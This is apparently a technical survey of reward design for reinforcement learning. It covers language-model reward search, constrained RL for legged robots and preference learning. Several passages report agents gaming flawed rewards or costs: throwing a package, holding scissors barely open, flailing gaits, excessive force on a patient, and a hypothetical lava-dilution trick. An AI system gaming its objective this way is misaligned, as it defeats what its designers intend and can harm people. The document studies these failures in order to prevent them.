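The most serious weakness of tests on recorded behaviour is that they miss behaviour nobody has seen, which training can produce if it earns more reward. In a set of ordinary CoastRunners races, faster boats might score more points, and every comparison might agree with the game's score, but none of the races would include a boat circling in a lagoon.

Varied samples reduce this risk. Muslimani and colleagues collected their trajectories from partly trained agents with different rewards, so the sample included several kinds of failure. Shi and Knox ask people about invented runs, which can cover combinations no agent has produced. But they define those runs by the values of the chosen reward terms, so a person can't object to something the terms leave out.

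The agent is the best source of new cases. After each training run, the designer can add the agent's highest-scoring behaviour to the comparisons and ask people to judge it. Each round covers only the behaviour that agent has found, and a longer run or a better algorithm may produce different behaviour. A designer who trains the final agent for longer than the test agents should therefore repeat the comparisons with the final agent's behaviour before using that agent.

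## Does automating the search fix it?

Language models can now run most of the tuning loop. They write a reward function as code, read the training results and revise the code. Code can express almost any formula, so the search can go beyond adjusting the weights of a fixed sum. It could find a missing term or a different form for the reward, as long as it has a way to measure which trained agents are better.

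### One round of the search

Most later systems follow the method that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eureka*. Their system, also called Eureka, gives the language model GPT-4 a short description of a task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what a reward could measure. One round has five steps:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions as Python programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each program that runs.
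3. The system scores each policy on the task metric, such as how often a robot hand manages to turn a cup over.
4. It keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.
5. It shows the language model that reward, along with the values of each term and of the task metric at several points in training, and asks for 16 revised versions.

The search stops after five rounds, having trained up to 80 policies. Ma, Liang and colleagues ran five searches per task, so they could train more policies on one task than Ubisoft did in its largest grid search.

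One of their examples is a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. One revision changed a constant in the rotation term from 20 to 30. Another replaced the distance between the fingertips and the object with a bounded measure of closeness, which also corrected the term's sign, since the original rewarded the hand for staying away. A third added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The first revision only adjusts a number, but the other two restructure the reward.

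The training values in step 5 matter. When the researchers showed the language model only the task metric, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Unlike the metric, which shows only that a reward failed, the values of the separate terms give some indication of why.

Eureka matched or beat the benchmarks' handwritten rewards on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. The learning algorithm used settings that suited the handwritten rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But the comparison doesn't show how well people would do with the same number of training runs.

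Eureka also improved on handwritten rewards, even poor ones, when it started from them. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at building a reward from them. The Hungry Thirsty experts fit this description, since they had the right four states but often chose the wrong numbers.

A better reward wasn't always enough. To make a simulated hand spin a pen, the researchers first trained it to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained it further on the spinning sequence with the same reward. A hand trained on the spinning sequence from the start never completed a cycle. As with the Lego bricks, the reward was adequate, but the agent needed an easier way to start learning.

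### What later rounds change

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 published methods in one framework, and compares six of them on simulated robot tasks. Five of the six had the same budget of five rounds, with eight rewards per round, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

REvolve, by Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), did best overall. It evolves several groups of rewards instead of refining a single winner. Hazra and colleagues designed it to rank agents by people's preferences, but BIRD ranked them by the benchmark's own measures, so REvolve's success there doesn't show whether human feedback helps. None of the other five methods consistently beat the rest.

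The first round can already produce a wide range of results. In one Eureka run on a button-pressing task, the best of the eight initial rewards led to 89% success and the worst to none. Later rounds added less and less. BIRD suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. If so, an automated search can get stuck the same way as a designer who only changes weights.

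As further evidence, they measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward, ignoring differences in scale and potential-based shaping. On ten manipulation tasks, this distance began well below that of random rewards and rose slightly over five rounds. That is compatible with retuning, but a reward could also gain or lose terms while staying equally far from the benchmark's.

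A similar system for Gran Turismo provides more direct evidence. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues refitted the weights of the system's generated rewards to match its best one, and the average correlation with that reward rose to nearly 1. The rewards must therefore have contained much the same information. But the researchers had asked the language model for weighted sums and told it to avoid new terms and major changes unless absolutely necessary, which may partly explain the lack of variety.

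They also refitted the weights of two poor rewards and retrained an agent on each. One agent improved. The other finished in better positions but collided more, even though its reward was almost perfectly correlated with the good reward.

More rounds help on some tasks. BIRD let Eureka generate 16 candidate reward functions and varied how many it generated per round. On seven of ten tasks this made little difference, but on three harder ones a single round of 16 did worst.

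They also tested 30 design choices, such as what to put in the prompt and which candidates to keep. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training when its return was highest
- summarising the feedback
- using task success as the score
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation

The simulator's source code, advice on reward engineering, and a breakdown of the task into subtasks had no clear benefit. The tests covered nine tasks and only some of the methods, so these features may still help elsewhere.

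While developing their own method, the authors added a check much like Ng's comparison of a good landing with a bad one. Before training, each reward had to give an expert's run a higher return than a random policy's. They dropped the check after it rejected none of roughly 600 rewards. Machine-written rewards seldom failed such an easy comparison on these tasks, so a designer would need harder comparisons to find their faults.

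### Searching for terms and weights separately

A good set of terms can lose to a worse one because the language model gave it bad weights. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) argues that language models are poor at numerical optimisation. In its system, URDP, the language model writes the terms and Bayesian optimisation sets the weights, using the results so far to choose which values to try next.

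R* (a system, not the best reward in the earlier formula) makes a similar division. It keeps a population of rewards made of separate modules (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025). A language model rewrites some of the rewards, and the system creates others by moving a module from one reward into another. For example, it could combine one reward's grasping term with another's lifting term.

R* sets the numbers within each reward by having the language model write several programs that compare short stretches of behaviour. According to the paper's lay summary, the system keeps a comparison only if at least three of five programs agree on it, then fits the reward's parameters to the comparisons it kept by preference learning. The summary reports that R* learned faster and reached higher final success than Eureka on eight manipulation tasks. However, BIRD found no consistent advantage for R* over Eureka.

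Voting removes some random errors, but the same language model writes all five comparison programs. If it leaves out something that matters, such as how hard a hand squeezes an object, they may all return the same wrong answer.

Other systems try to keep the search from settling too early. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the rewards in a tree, so the search can return to an earlier branch, and uses separate operations for changing structure and changing weights. *R²E* (2026) gives language models different roles, some for trying new ideas and others for careful refinement. *R²E* does not resolve how to decide when the search should stop, which a designer who tunes by hand must also decide.

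### Judging behaviour from video

Eureka needs a task metric, and that metric can miss much of what the task requires. In one simulated task, a humanoid robot has to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a goal. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards from Eureka led the robot to throw the package. The package reached the goal, so the metric counted this as a success.

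Their own system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, watches the trained robot and scores each subtask. In one round the robot leaned its torso on the box instead of using both hands. RDA changed the reward for moving the box to

forward reward = progress × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If the left-hand contact is 1 and the right-hand contact is 0.1, the robot now receives only a tenth of the reward for progress. If either hand makes no contact, it receives nothing. Under a weighted sum, the robot could push with its torso, collect the full reward for progress and lose only the reward for hand contact. A larger weight on contact might have fixed this, but it might also have encouraged the robot to stand still with both hands on the box.

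Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on four humanoid tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka scored 0.47. But RDA completed the tasks less often, 42% of the time compared with 52% for Eureka. In the basketball task, RDA's reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it, much as the grasping reward had kept the Lego robot from stacking.

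GPT-4.1 scored how well the robots followed instructions by judging videos of them. RDA used GPT-5 to judge videos during the search. If the two models miss the same failures, the scores overstate how well RDA's robots followed the instructions.

Video also leaves out quantities such as force and exact speed. In BIRD's tests, RDA performed less consistently on humanoid tasks and on tasks in which a robot assists a patient. BIRD suggests giving the judge measurements of whatever the task depends on.

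### A new reward for Gran Turismo

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues had no adequate metric for their task, because they wanted an agent that won races and was a good sport. Their system wrote ten rewards per round, used the trajectory alignment coefficient to pick five and trained an agent on each. A vision-language model described each pair of agents from video and game data, and a language model chose the better one. One of the researchers then watched the top-ranked agent and wrote comments for the next round.

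They ran the system ten times, with four rounds each, and compared the results with GT Sophy. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version of the system | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
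| Ten rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The full system got close to a reward that had taken experts years to refine, and sometimes beat it. The person's comments seem to have mattered most for good conduct, since valid agents fell from ten to three without them. The difference between three and one in the last column could easily be luck.

These agents raced on one track, in one car, against the game's built-in drivers. The researchers used contact time and time off the track as proxies for sportsmanship, although stewards would also consider who caused a collision.

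The automated judge agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while those people agreed with each other 79% of the time. With video alone, the judge's agreement fell to 63%, so it relied heavily on the game's numerical data. The alignment coefficient probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict results reliably and each run collected only ten per round.

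Automation reduced the researchers' work more than it reduced computing time. Each run of the search trained 20 agents for a fifth of GT Sophy's usual training length. Since GT Sophy usually trains for ten days, that is roughly 40 days of machine time, although many of the agents could train in parallel. The final agent then trained for the full length, five times as long as the agents the judge had evaluated. Knox and colleagues had warned about this difference in training length, but every final agent from the full system was still valid.

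### How often machine-written rewards fail

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted two kinds of failure among rewards that Eureka and URDP generated for 20 robot-hand tasks. The failures were reward hacking and what the paper calls optimisation collapse, in which the agent learns almost nothing.

| System | Agent learns almost nothing | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
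| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

A reward term can look sensible in the code and still fail. In one example, the agent had to open a pair of scissors, and the reward included a term for how far open they were. The agent held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward. In another, two hands had to lift a pot, and a term for the pot's upward speed gave such an erratic signal that the agent failed to learn.

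These percentages cover all the rewards that the systems generated, not just the ones they selected. With a reliable task metric, a search will usually discard both kinds because agents trained with them score badly. The failures then waste computing time. One further round of search took Yang and colleagues about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Without a reliable metric, the search depends on a judge to notice that the scissors are barely open.

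Yang and colleagues propose to avoid many of these failures by learning which reward terms affect success. They varied the reward weights on 14 tasks, recorded how well the trained agents did, and built a model of how the weights relate to performance. A language model used that model to write rewards for six new tasks without revision, and the average success rate was 85%. The method still needs a sound measure of success for the tasks it learns from.

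### What the score leaves out

Suppose one candidate reward in ten leads to the behaviour the designer wants. A person who tries four rewards, about as many as the Hungry Thirsty experts tried, has a 34% chance of trying at least one that works. A batch of 16 has an 81% chance of containing one. That is a large advantage if the behaviour the designer wants also scores highest.

Now suppose that one candidate in ten leads to bad behaviour that scores higher than any behaviour the designer wants. The same batch has an 81% chance of containing at least one such candidate, and the search will select it. Trying more candidates makes this more likely. For example, a language model may propose a term for keeping the delivery robot away from people. But if the score counts only clean arrivals, the search will drop that term when it makes the robot miss even a few deliveries.

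BIRD reports high-scoring bad behaviour in trained agents. Two authors rated video clips for whether the robot completed the task and whether it moved as they would expect. The clips included 67 learned policies for a humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine of these earned more than 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed wildly.

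There were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They often disagreed about what looked natural on other tasks, but for the humanoids, 70 of 73 ratings were at the bottom of the scale. Two simple hand-written controllers, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much reward as the learned policies. The benchmark's reward was therefore at fault, and a better search for ways to maximise it would not have helped.

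Some designers may not mind unnatural movement, but some of the omissions were dangerous. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on its benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Ma, Liang and colleagues replaced the metric with a person's written comments when they taught a simulated humanoid to run. It ran a little slower than the humanoid from Eureka's ordinary search, but its gait was more stable. A large majority of the 20 people who watched videos of both preferred the slower one.

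## When should a penalty become a constraint?

Ubisoft's designers had to guess which penalty in a weighted sum would keep their character out of lava often enough. A constraint lets the designer state how often the character may be in lava, and the training algorithm then searches for the penalty.

### A limit in place of a weight

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. Let J_R(π) be the average return of policy π, J_k(π) its average total for cost k, and d_k the limit on that cost. The problem is then to

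maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k

Under a constraint, a high return can't make up for breaking the limit, and a policy earns nothing extra by staying far below it. With a penalty, the agent can always trade the penalty against reward, so a high enough return can offset a violation, and staying further below the limit can still earn more.

The costs can be any quantities, so a limit on them can be as hard to interpret as a penalty weight. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), for example, first trained an agent without constraints to find the normal range of costs. Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by using only costs that are 1 on a step where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps with that behaviour, so a designer can understand a limit such as 0.01 for lava, or 1% of steps.

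To require a behaviour, the designer limits how often it is absent, so "look at the marker 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time". With ordinary rewards, an agent may delay finishing an episode to collect more of a bonus, or end it early to escape a penalty.

### How the algorithm finds the weight

The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine the return and the constraints in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

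L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k)

Each λ_k is a Lagrange multiplier and can't be negative. For a given policy, the worst-case multipliers are those that make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks a limit, the bracket for that limit is positive, so raising its multiplier lowers L without bound. If the policy meets every limit, setting all the multipliers to zero gives the smallest L, which is J_R(π). The policy with the highest L under worst-case multipliers is therefore the one with the highest return among those that meet every limit.

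In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy using the reward

R − Σ λ_k C_k

where C_k is the cost on the current step. Then it measures each cost and moves each multiplier in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ_k is −(J_k − d_k), so the update is

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + β(J_k − d_k))

where β sets the size of the step. Suppose the lava limit is 1% and β is 10. If the character spends 5% of its time in lava, the multiplier rises by 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. If it spends no time there, the multiplier falls by 0.1.

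At any moment, the agent is still training on a weighted sum. The algorithm raises a penalty that is too weak and lowers one that is stronger than necessary, as a designer does in the tuning loop, but it does this within a single training run and adjusts each weight according to its own cost. A new requirement adds a multiplier to the same run, whereas in a grid search it multiplies the number of runs.

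This also means that a multiplier can't select a policy that no weight would select. The earlier example had a reckless policy A, a timid policy B and a compromise C, with a 5% limit on violations. Below a weight of about 13.3, A is best and exceeds the limit by 25 percentage points, so the multiplier rises. Above 13.3, B is best and is 5 points under the limit, so the multiplier falls a fifth as fast. The multiplier therefore hovers around 13.3. If the agent always finds the best policy for the current weight, it follows A after about one update in six and B after the rest. Its average violation rate over training meets the limit exactly, but the final policy is either A or B, never C. On a curved front, such as the one where a 5% limit required a weight of 22.4, the multiplier can settle at the right value, and the policy can settle too.

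### When a multiplier runs away

A multiplier keeps rising as long as the agent breaks the limit, which causes trouble if the limit is impossible to meet. To show this, Roy and colleagues required the agent never to touch the ground, then replaced this impossible limit with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier grew until the agent's estimates of future reward diverged and its performance collapsed.

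Their remedy was to make the multipliers share a fixed total:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The algorithm now adjusts the z values, and the main reward gets the remaining weight. One constraint can still dominate, but no multiplier can exceed 1. In the same test, learning remained stable.

Multipliers can also overshoot. This happened in preliminary experiments when the researchers updated them very often using large samples of past behaviour, much of it from earlier versions of the policy. They settled on one update every 2,000 steps, using only data from those steps. A strict limit makes overshooting slow to correct. With a limit of 1%, an update at a violation rate of 5% raises an ordinary multiplier by 0.04β, while an update at a rate of zero lowers it by only 0.01β, so it takes four updates without violations to reverse the increase.

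### Five limits at once

With these shared multipliers, the Ubisoft team trained the character to reach its goal under five limits. Three came from the grid searches and covered lava, energy and looking away from the marker. The other two capped the character's time above a set speed at 1% and its time off the ground at 40%. The character could also observe its running violation rates, so it could account for how close it was to each limit.

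| Limits | Training steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five alone | 3 million | Met the limit and reached the goal |
| All five | 10 million | Met every limit but never learned to reach the goal |
| All five, plus a minimum success rate | 10 million | Met every limit and reached the goal |
| The same, with the success multiplier also weighting the main reward | 10 million | The same result, but much sooner |

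In the second row, the agent found a trivial way to satisfy the constraints and stuck with it. To learn to reach the goal, it would have had to pass through policies that violated some of them. This was harder because the main reward and the constraints shared a fixed total weight. The constraints took most of it while the agent was still trying to meet them, leaving little for the main reward.

The team therefore made success a constraint too, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short, the multiplier on success rises and can outweigh the others. Because success is a sparse signal, the final version weights the main reward, including its shaping bonus, by either its leftover weight or the success multiplier, whichever is larger. This gives the agent useful feedback long before its first success.

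Roy and colleagues also tested this version on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and tunnels. The agent met four limits and completed the task, but training took up to 50 million steps.

The runs with several limits lasted longer than the grid-search runs, so the two can't be compared directly. The single-limit runs were the same length as the grid-search runs, but the team tested only one requirement, the marker, alone with fixed penalties, and there the penalties worked as well. A constrained run still took only as many steps as about three grid-search runs, not counting the work of finding out why the plain method failed and changing it.

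### Constraints on legged robots

Legged robots have many natural limits, such as the most torque a motor can safely produce, but *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) notes that learned controllers rarely take constraints into account. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) were an exception. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, they used three reward terms and 11 constraints to train controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. Similar controllers often had ten or more reward terms. The only reward weight they changed between robots was the one on torque, though they also adjusted some of the constraint limits to suit each robot's size and shape.

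Two of the robots were physical machines that walked over slopes, stairs and loose planks. The researchers checked three limits for one of them, using about 25 minutes of outdoor sensor data. The violation rates were 0.7% for joint angles, 0.1% for joint speeds and 0.2% for torques, all below the allowed 2.5%.

Kim and colleagues used logarithmic barriers instead of multipliers. For each constraint, the algorithm adds

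log(d_k − J_k) / t

to the objective, where t sets how sharply the barrier acts. This term changes little while the cost is far below the limit but falls steeply as the cost approaches it. The strength of the barrier doesn't adapt during training, but one setting worked for all seven robots.

They also compared penalties with constraints on a simple simulated robot that kept hitting things with its body, slid its feet and had the wrong gait. Correcting these faults with penalties took nine rounds. A weight of 100 on sliding was too small, and 10,000 stopped the sliding but cut the reward for speed from 0.96 to 0.78. After they settled on 1,000, correcting the gait made the feet slide a little more. With constraints, they needed one round for each fault, and the final speed reward was 0.92, compared with 0.87 with penalties. This is a single example from the inventors of the method, and the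 number of penalty rounds depended on which weights they tried.

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart et al., 2024) takes a simpler approach. When the robot breaks a limit, the algorithm treats the episode as ending with some probability, so the robot loses that share of its future reward. Suppose the robot expects 1 unit of reward per step and γ is 0.99, which makes its future reward worth 100. If a violation has a termination probability of 0.25, the robot loses 25. Doubling every reward would double this loss too, so the designer doesn't have to match the penalty to the scale of the reward. The probability also rises with the size of the violation, which gives the robot an incentive to reduce violations it can't yet avoid.

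A physical four-legged robot trained this way crossed stairs, a slope and a platform in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies the method to Bolt, a robot that walks on two pointed feet. But the designer still has to choose the maximum termination probability for each limit, and can't tell from that number how often the robot will break the limit.

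Multipliers have also worked on a physical robot. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted BRUCE, a 70 cm humanoid, to walk using less energy. They first tried nine weights for an energy penalty. Small weights hardly reduced energy use, and large ones made the robot fall. They then limited energy use to 60 joules per 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts, and also limited the difference between the robot's left and right steps.

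| Controller on the physical robot | Motor power | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with a model of the robot | 9.12 W | 0.124 m/s |
| Reinforcement learning with penalties | 3.91 W | 0.126 m/s |
| Reinforcement learning with limits | 1.75 W | 0.122 m/s |

The researchers selected runs with similar speeds for this comparison. Chane-Sane et al. and Kim et al. both avoided multipliers, partly because they considered them unstable and sensitive to their settings. But when Huang et al. varied the multiplier's step size a hundredfold in simulation, energy use still ended up at about 60 joules. They updated the multipliers with Adam, which adapts the size of each step, and this may have helped. A multiplier can also respond to the current violation and its trend as well as to the accumulated total. *LOCU* (2026) uses algorithms with such updates as baselines in tests where robots start out breaking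 several limits at once.

### Somebody still has to choose the limits

Kim and colleagues read the maximum joint speeds and torques from the file that describes each robot's hardware. They set other limits by judgement, using training logs for sliding and unwanted body movement, and online videos of the two-legged robot walking for the range of its hips.

Energy has no natural limit, because a designer would always prefer the robot to use less. Huang and colleagues tried 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose the lowest at which the robot learned to walk reliably within a set time. A finer search then found that 50 also worked. Five limits aren't many fewer than nine weights, so the constraint saved them few runs. But they could start from the 100 joules that their earlier controller used and work down, whereas a designer can't tell from a weight of −0.02 how much energy the robot will use.

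The choice of limits can matter more than the choice between limits and penalties. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulation, a carefully designed smoothness penalty did better than three older constraint methods on several measures. The controller changed its leg commands at an average of 5.9 radians per second with the penalty, compared with 6.7 to 9.1 with the older methods.

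Those methods treated the body as a whole, although the legs have to react quickly and the arms should stay still. Panchal and colleagues measured an ordinary walking controller and used the results to set separate limits. They allowed joint accelerations of 600 radians per second squared in the legs but only 20 in the arms. In simulation, the rate for the arms was 1.63 with the termination method and one set of limits for the whole body. It fell to 0.83 with separate limits, and to 0.65 when the algorithm also penalised the robot from 70% of each limit. On the physical robot, the rate was 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the smoothness penalty. The same limits worked on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes.

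The early warning added a new setting to tune. When the warning started at 50% of each limit, training collapsed and the robot broke its limits more often.

### Limits that the agent cannot meet yet

An untrained robot breaks almost every limit, so it learned nothing when Chane-Sane and colleagues ended all future reward at any violation. They kept this rule only for body collisions and hard footfalls. For the other limits, they raised the maximum termination probability from 5% to 25% during training, so that the robot could explore before the limits became stricter.

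A logarithmic barrier has a form of the same problem, because the logarithm is undefined when the cost is above the limit. Kim and colleagues replace the limit with a temporary one just above the current cost. If the limit is 2.5% and the robot is breaking it 30% of the time, the temporary limit is 30.05%. The barrier pushes the cost down, and the temporary limit follows it down until the real limit applies.

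Limits can also be feasible one at a time but hard to learn together. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of constraints on BRUCE from two to five, the robot fell sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tried met the limit on self-collisions. They suggest that humanoids have less room for error than four-legged robots, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the two-legged robot that Kim and colleagues trained in simulation met 11 constraints. Huang and colleagues also say their algorithm may have lacked the information it needed to predict self-collisions, in which case a looser limit or a different weight wouldn't have helped.

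An agent may therefore fail to meet a limit that is achievable. A designer can check whether a limit is achievable by training the agent with that limit alone, as Roy's team did with each of theirs. If the agent meets every limit separately but not together, the limits may conflict, or the agent may need help getting started, as the Ubisoft character did.

### What an average permits

A limit on an average doesn't control how the violations are spread, as with the delivery robot that was reckless one day in six. If all episodes are equally long, a 1% limit on time in lava allows the character to spend one whole episode in every hundred there. Limiting the chance of a violation at each step, as Chane-Sane and colleagues do, has the same problem, because that chance is still an average over all the steps the robot takes.

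The designer can count the disaster itself as a separate cost with a much lower limit, but the algorithm then has very little data. Suppose the limit is one fall per million steps and the algorithm updates its multipliers every 2,000 steps. Even a robot that falls ten times as often as the limit allows will have no falls before about 98% of updates, and the multiplier will drop a little at each of those updates.

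Testing can also miss rare failures. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports no falls, no contact except at the feet and no excessive impacts in 5,000 test episodes. That is a strong result, but a controller that failed on average once in 1,700 episodes would still have about a 5% chance of passing the same test.

Another option is to check the robot's commands while it operates. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) places a trained walking policy inside a program that enforces limits. The physical robot still sometimes exceeded its joint speed limits. The program relies on a model of the robot, whose predictions were less accurate on hardware than in simulation.

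None of this makes training itself safe, because a multiplier rises only after the agent has broken a limit. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which adjusts reward weights during training to keep a robot within its limits, says that no earlier method could guarantee near-zero violations while a robot learns. Most of these robots learned in simulation, where a fall causes no physical damage.

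### Gaming the cost

An agent can exploit a badly measured cost just as it can exploit a badly measured reward. Suppose a constraint limits the share of time a character spends in lava. If the character crosses two lava cells on a 40-step journey, it is in lava for 5% of the episode. If it also waits on safe ground for 160 steps, the share falls to 1%, even though it crosses the same amount of lava. Waiting delays the reward for reaching the goal, but the constraint takes priority over reward. Roy and colleagues don't report this behaviour, but a designer could prevent it by limiting the number of lava steps per episode.

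BRUCE's energy penalty has a gap too. It multiplies each motor's torque by its speed, so it is zero when a motor holds a joint still against a load, although a real electric motor uses power to do this. The robot walked with straighter knees and less knee torque, so it doesn't seem to have exploited the gap, but a robot that spent more time standing might.

Removing a constraint can make violations much more common. In the simulated lunar robot, removing one constraint raised the share of time the robot spent beyond the corresponding limit from 6.45% to 52.91%. The reward alone did little to keep the robot within that limit.

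### Which penalties to convert

A constraint suits a requirement with a known acceptable level, especially when meeting it interferes with the main task. If less of a quantity is always better, a penalty matches the designer's intent more closely. Kim and colleagues use both for torque. A penalty discourages the robot from using more than it needs, and a constraint keeps each motor within its rated maximum.

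Some penalties, such as Ubisoft's for looking away from the marker, already work and don't need converting.

A designer can also convert too much of the reward into constraints. Chane-Sane and colleagues tried replacing the reward for following speed commands with a constraint requiring the robot to stay within 0.2 metres per second of the commanded speed. They also tried applying their style limits, such as keeping the body level, on all terrain instead of only on flat ground.

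| Version on the physical robot | Obstacles crossed | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward, style limits on flat ground | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint, style limits on flat ground | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

When speed was a reward, the robot often did not attempt to climb the stairs sideways. Making speed a constraint turned standing still into a violation, so the robot climbed more often but strained its motors more. The task and the torque limit were now both constraints, and their termination probabilities set their relative priority, much as weights would have.

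The style limits failed because a robot can't keep its body level while climbing onto a platform as high as its own body. With those limits applied everywhere, it completed the climb in only 17.5% of attempts.

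## When should the reward be learned from human judgements?

A constraint needs a quantity to limit, and some goals don't have one. A formula for a good backflip is hard to write, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. Preference learning, which fits a reward to such comparisons, suits goals that people can recognise but can't easily measure or demonstrate. A designer's draft reward is another source of judgement, because even a faulty draft is evidence about the goal.

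### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips using a reward learned from human judgements. For each pair of clips, one or two seconds long, the researchers chose the better one, called the two equal or skipped the pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

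Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the rewards that a neural network predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person.
3. The system adjusts the network to fit the person's answers so far.

The third process uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns pairwise comparisons into scores. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the network predicts for the two clips. The model gives the probability that the person prefers clip 1 as

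P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The loss for each comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, and training reduces the sum of these losses. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, then P, the probability that the person chooses clip 1, is 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they choose clip 2. Choosing clip 2 also produces a gradient on the gap between the two rewards that is 2.7 times as large and in the opposite direction, so answers to which the model gave a low probability change the reward most.

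A single wrong click could therefore cause a large loss. If the network scores clip 1 higher than clip 2 by 10 and the person clicks on clip 2 by mistake, the loss is about 10. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the probability of either answer above 5% and the loss below 3.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. On robot tasks, a network that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores.

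To measure how much performance the method loses, the researchers hid the rewards of eight standard robot tasks and collected 700 human comparisons for each. The agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real rewards. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm trained on the game's score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, and people tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, so their answers worked like a shaping bonus.

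### When it is still tuning

Preference learning doesn't always change the form of the reward. If the predicted reward is a weighted sum of fixed terms, human comparisons can only determine the weights of those terms.

Two of the delivery robot's routes had the same total on every term, but one passed close to people at work. R₁ therefore equals R₂ under any weights, so P is 0.5. Each comparison between the routes has a loss of 0.69, and collecting thousands more won't reduce it. If the robot's observations show where the people are, a neural network that receives those positions and the robot's own can reduce the loss by learning to reward distance from people, even though nobody wrote that term.

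The reward network also needs enough of the history as input. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes training Hopper to do two backflips in one jump, using 300 human comparisons. The second rotation looks just like the first, so the reward has to depend on how many the robot has already done. The agent succeeded when the reward network took the history as input, but failed when the reward was based only on the current step.

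Learning a reward from raw observations can take a lot of data and still give poor results. Muslimani and colleagues trained reward networks on the raw states and actions of Hopper, this time for its standard hopping task, using an average of 5,700 comparisons from each annotator. Their agents earned about 1,000 on the benchmark's reward, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on that reward directly. Some of the gap may exist because the annotators didn't want exactly what the benchmark measures. The comparisons also came from an existing dataset, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour.

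### Driving styles in Gran Turismo

Muslimani and colleagues also used preferences to set weights in *Gran Turismo 7*. They compared the Bradley–Terry loss with their own, Soft-TAC, the smoothed version of the alignment coefficient that they had used to fit the Lunar Lander weights. For each comparison, let g be the return of the preferred run minus the return of the rejected one. The Soft-TAC loss is the average of

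1 − tanh(αg)

where α sets how sharply the loss responds to g. The two losses treat bad mistakes very differently. If the reward ranks a pair wrongly by 5, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes to correct it with a force of 0.99. With α = 1, Soft-TAC pushes with a force of 0.0002, because the tanh curve is nearly flat there. It practically ignores comparisons that the current reward gets badly wrong.

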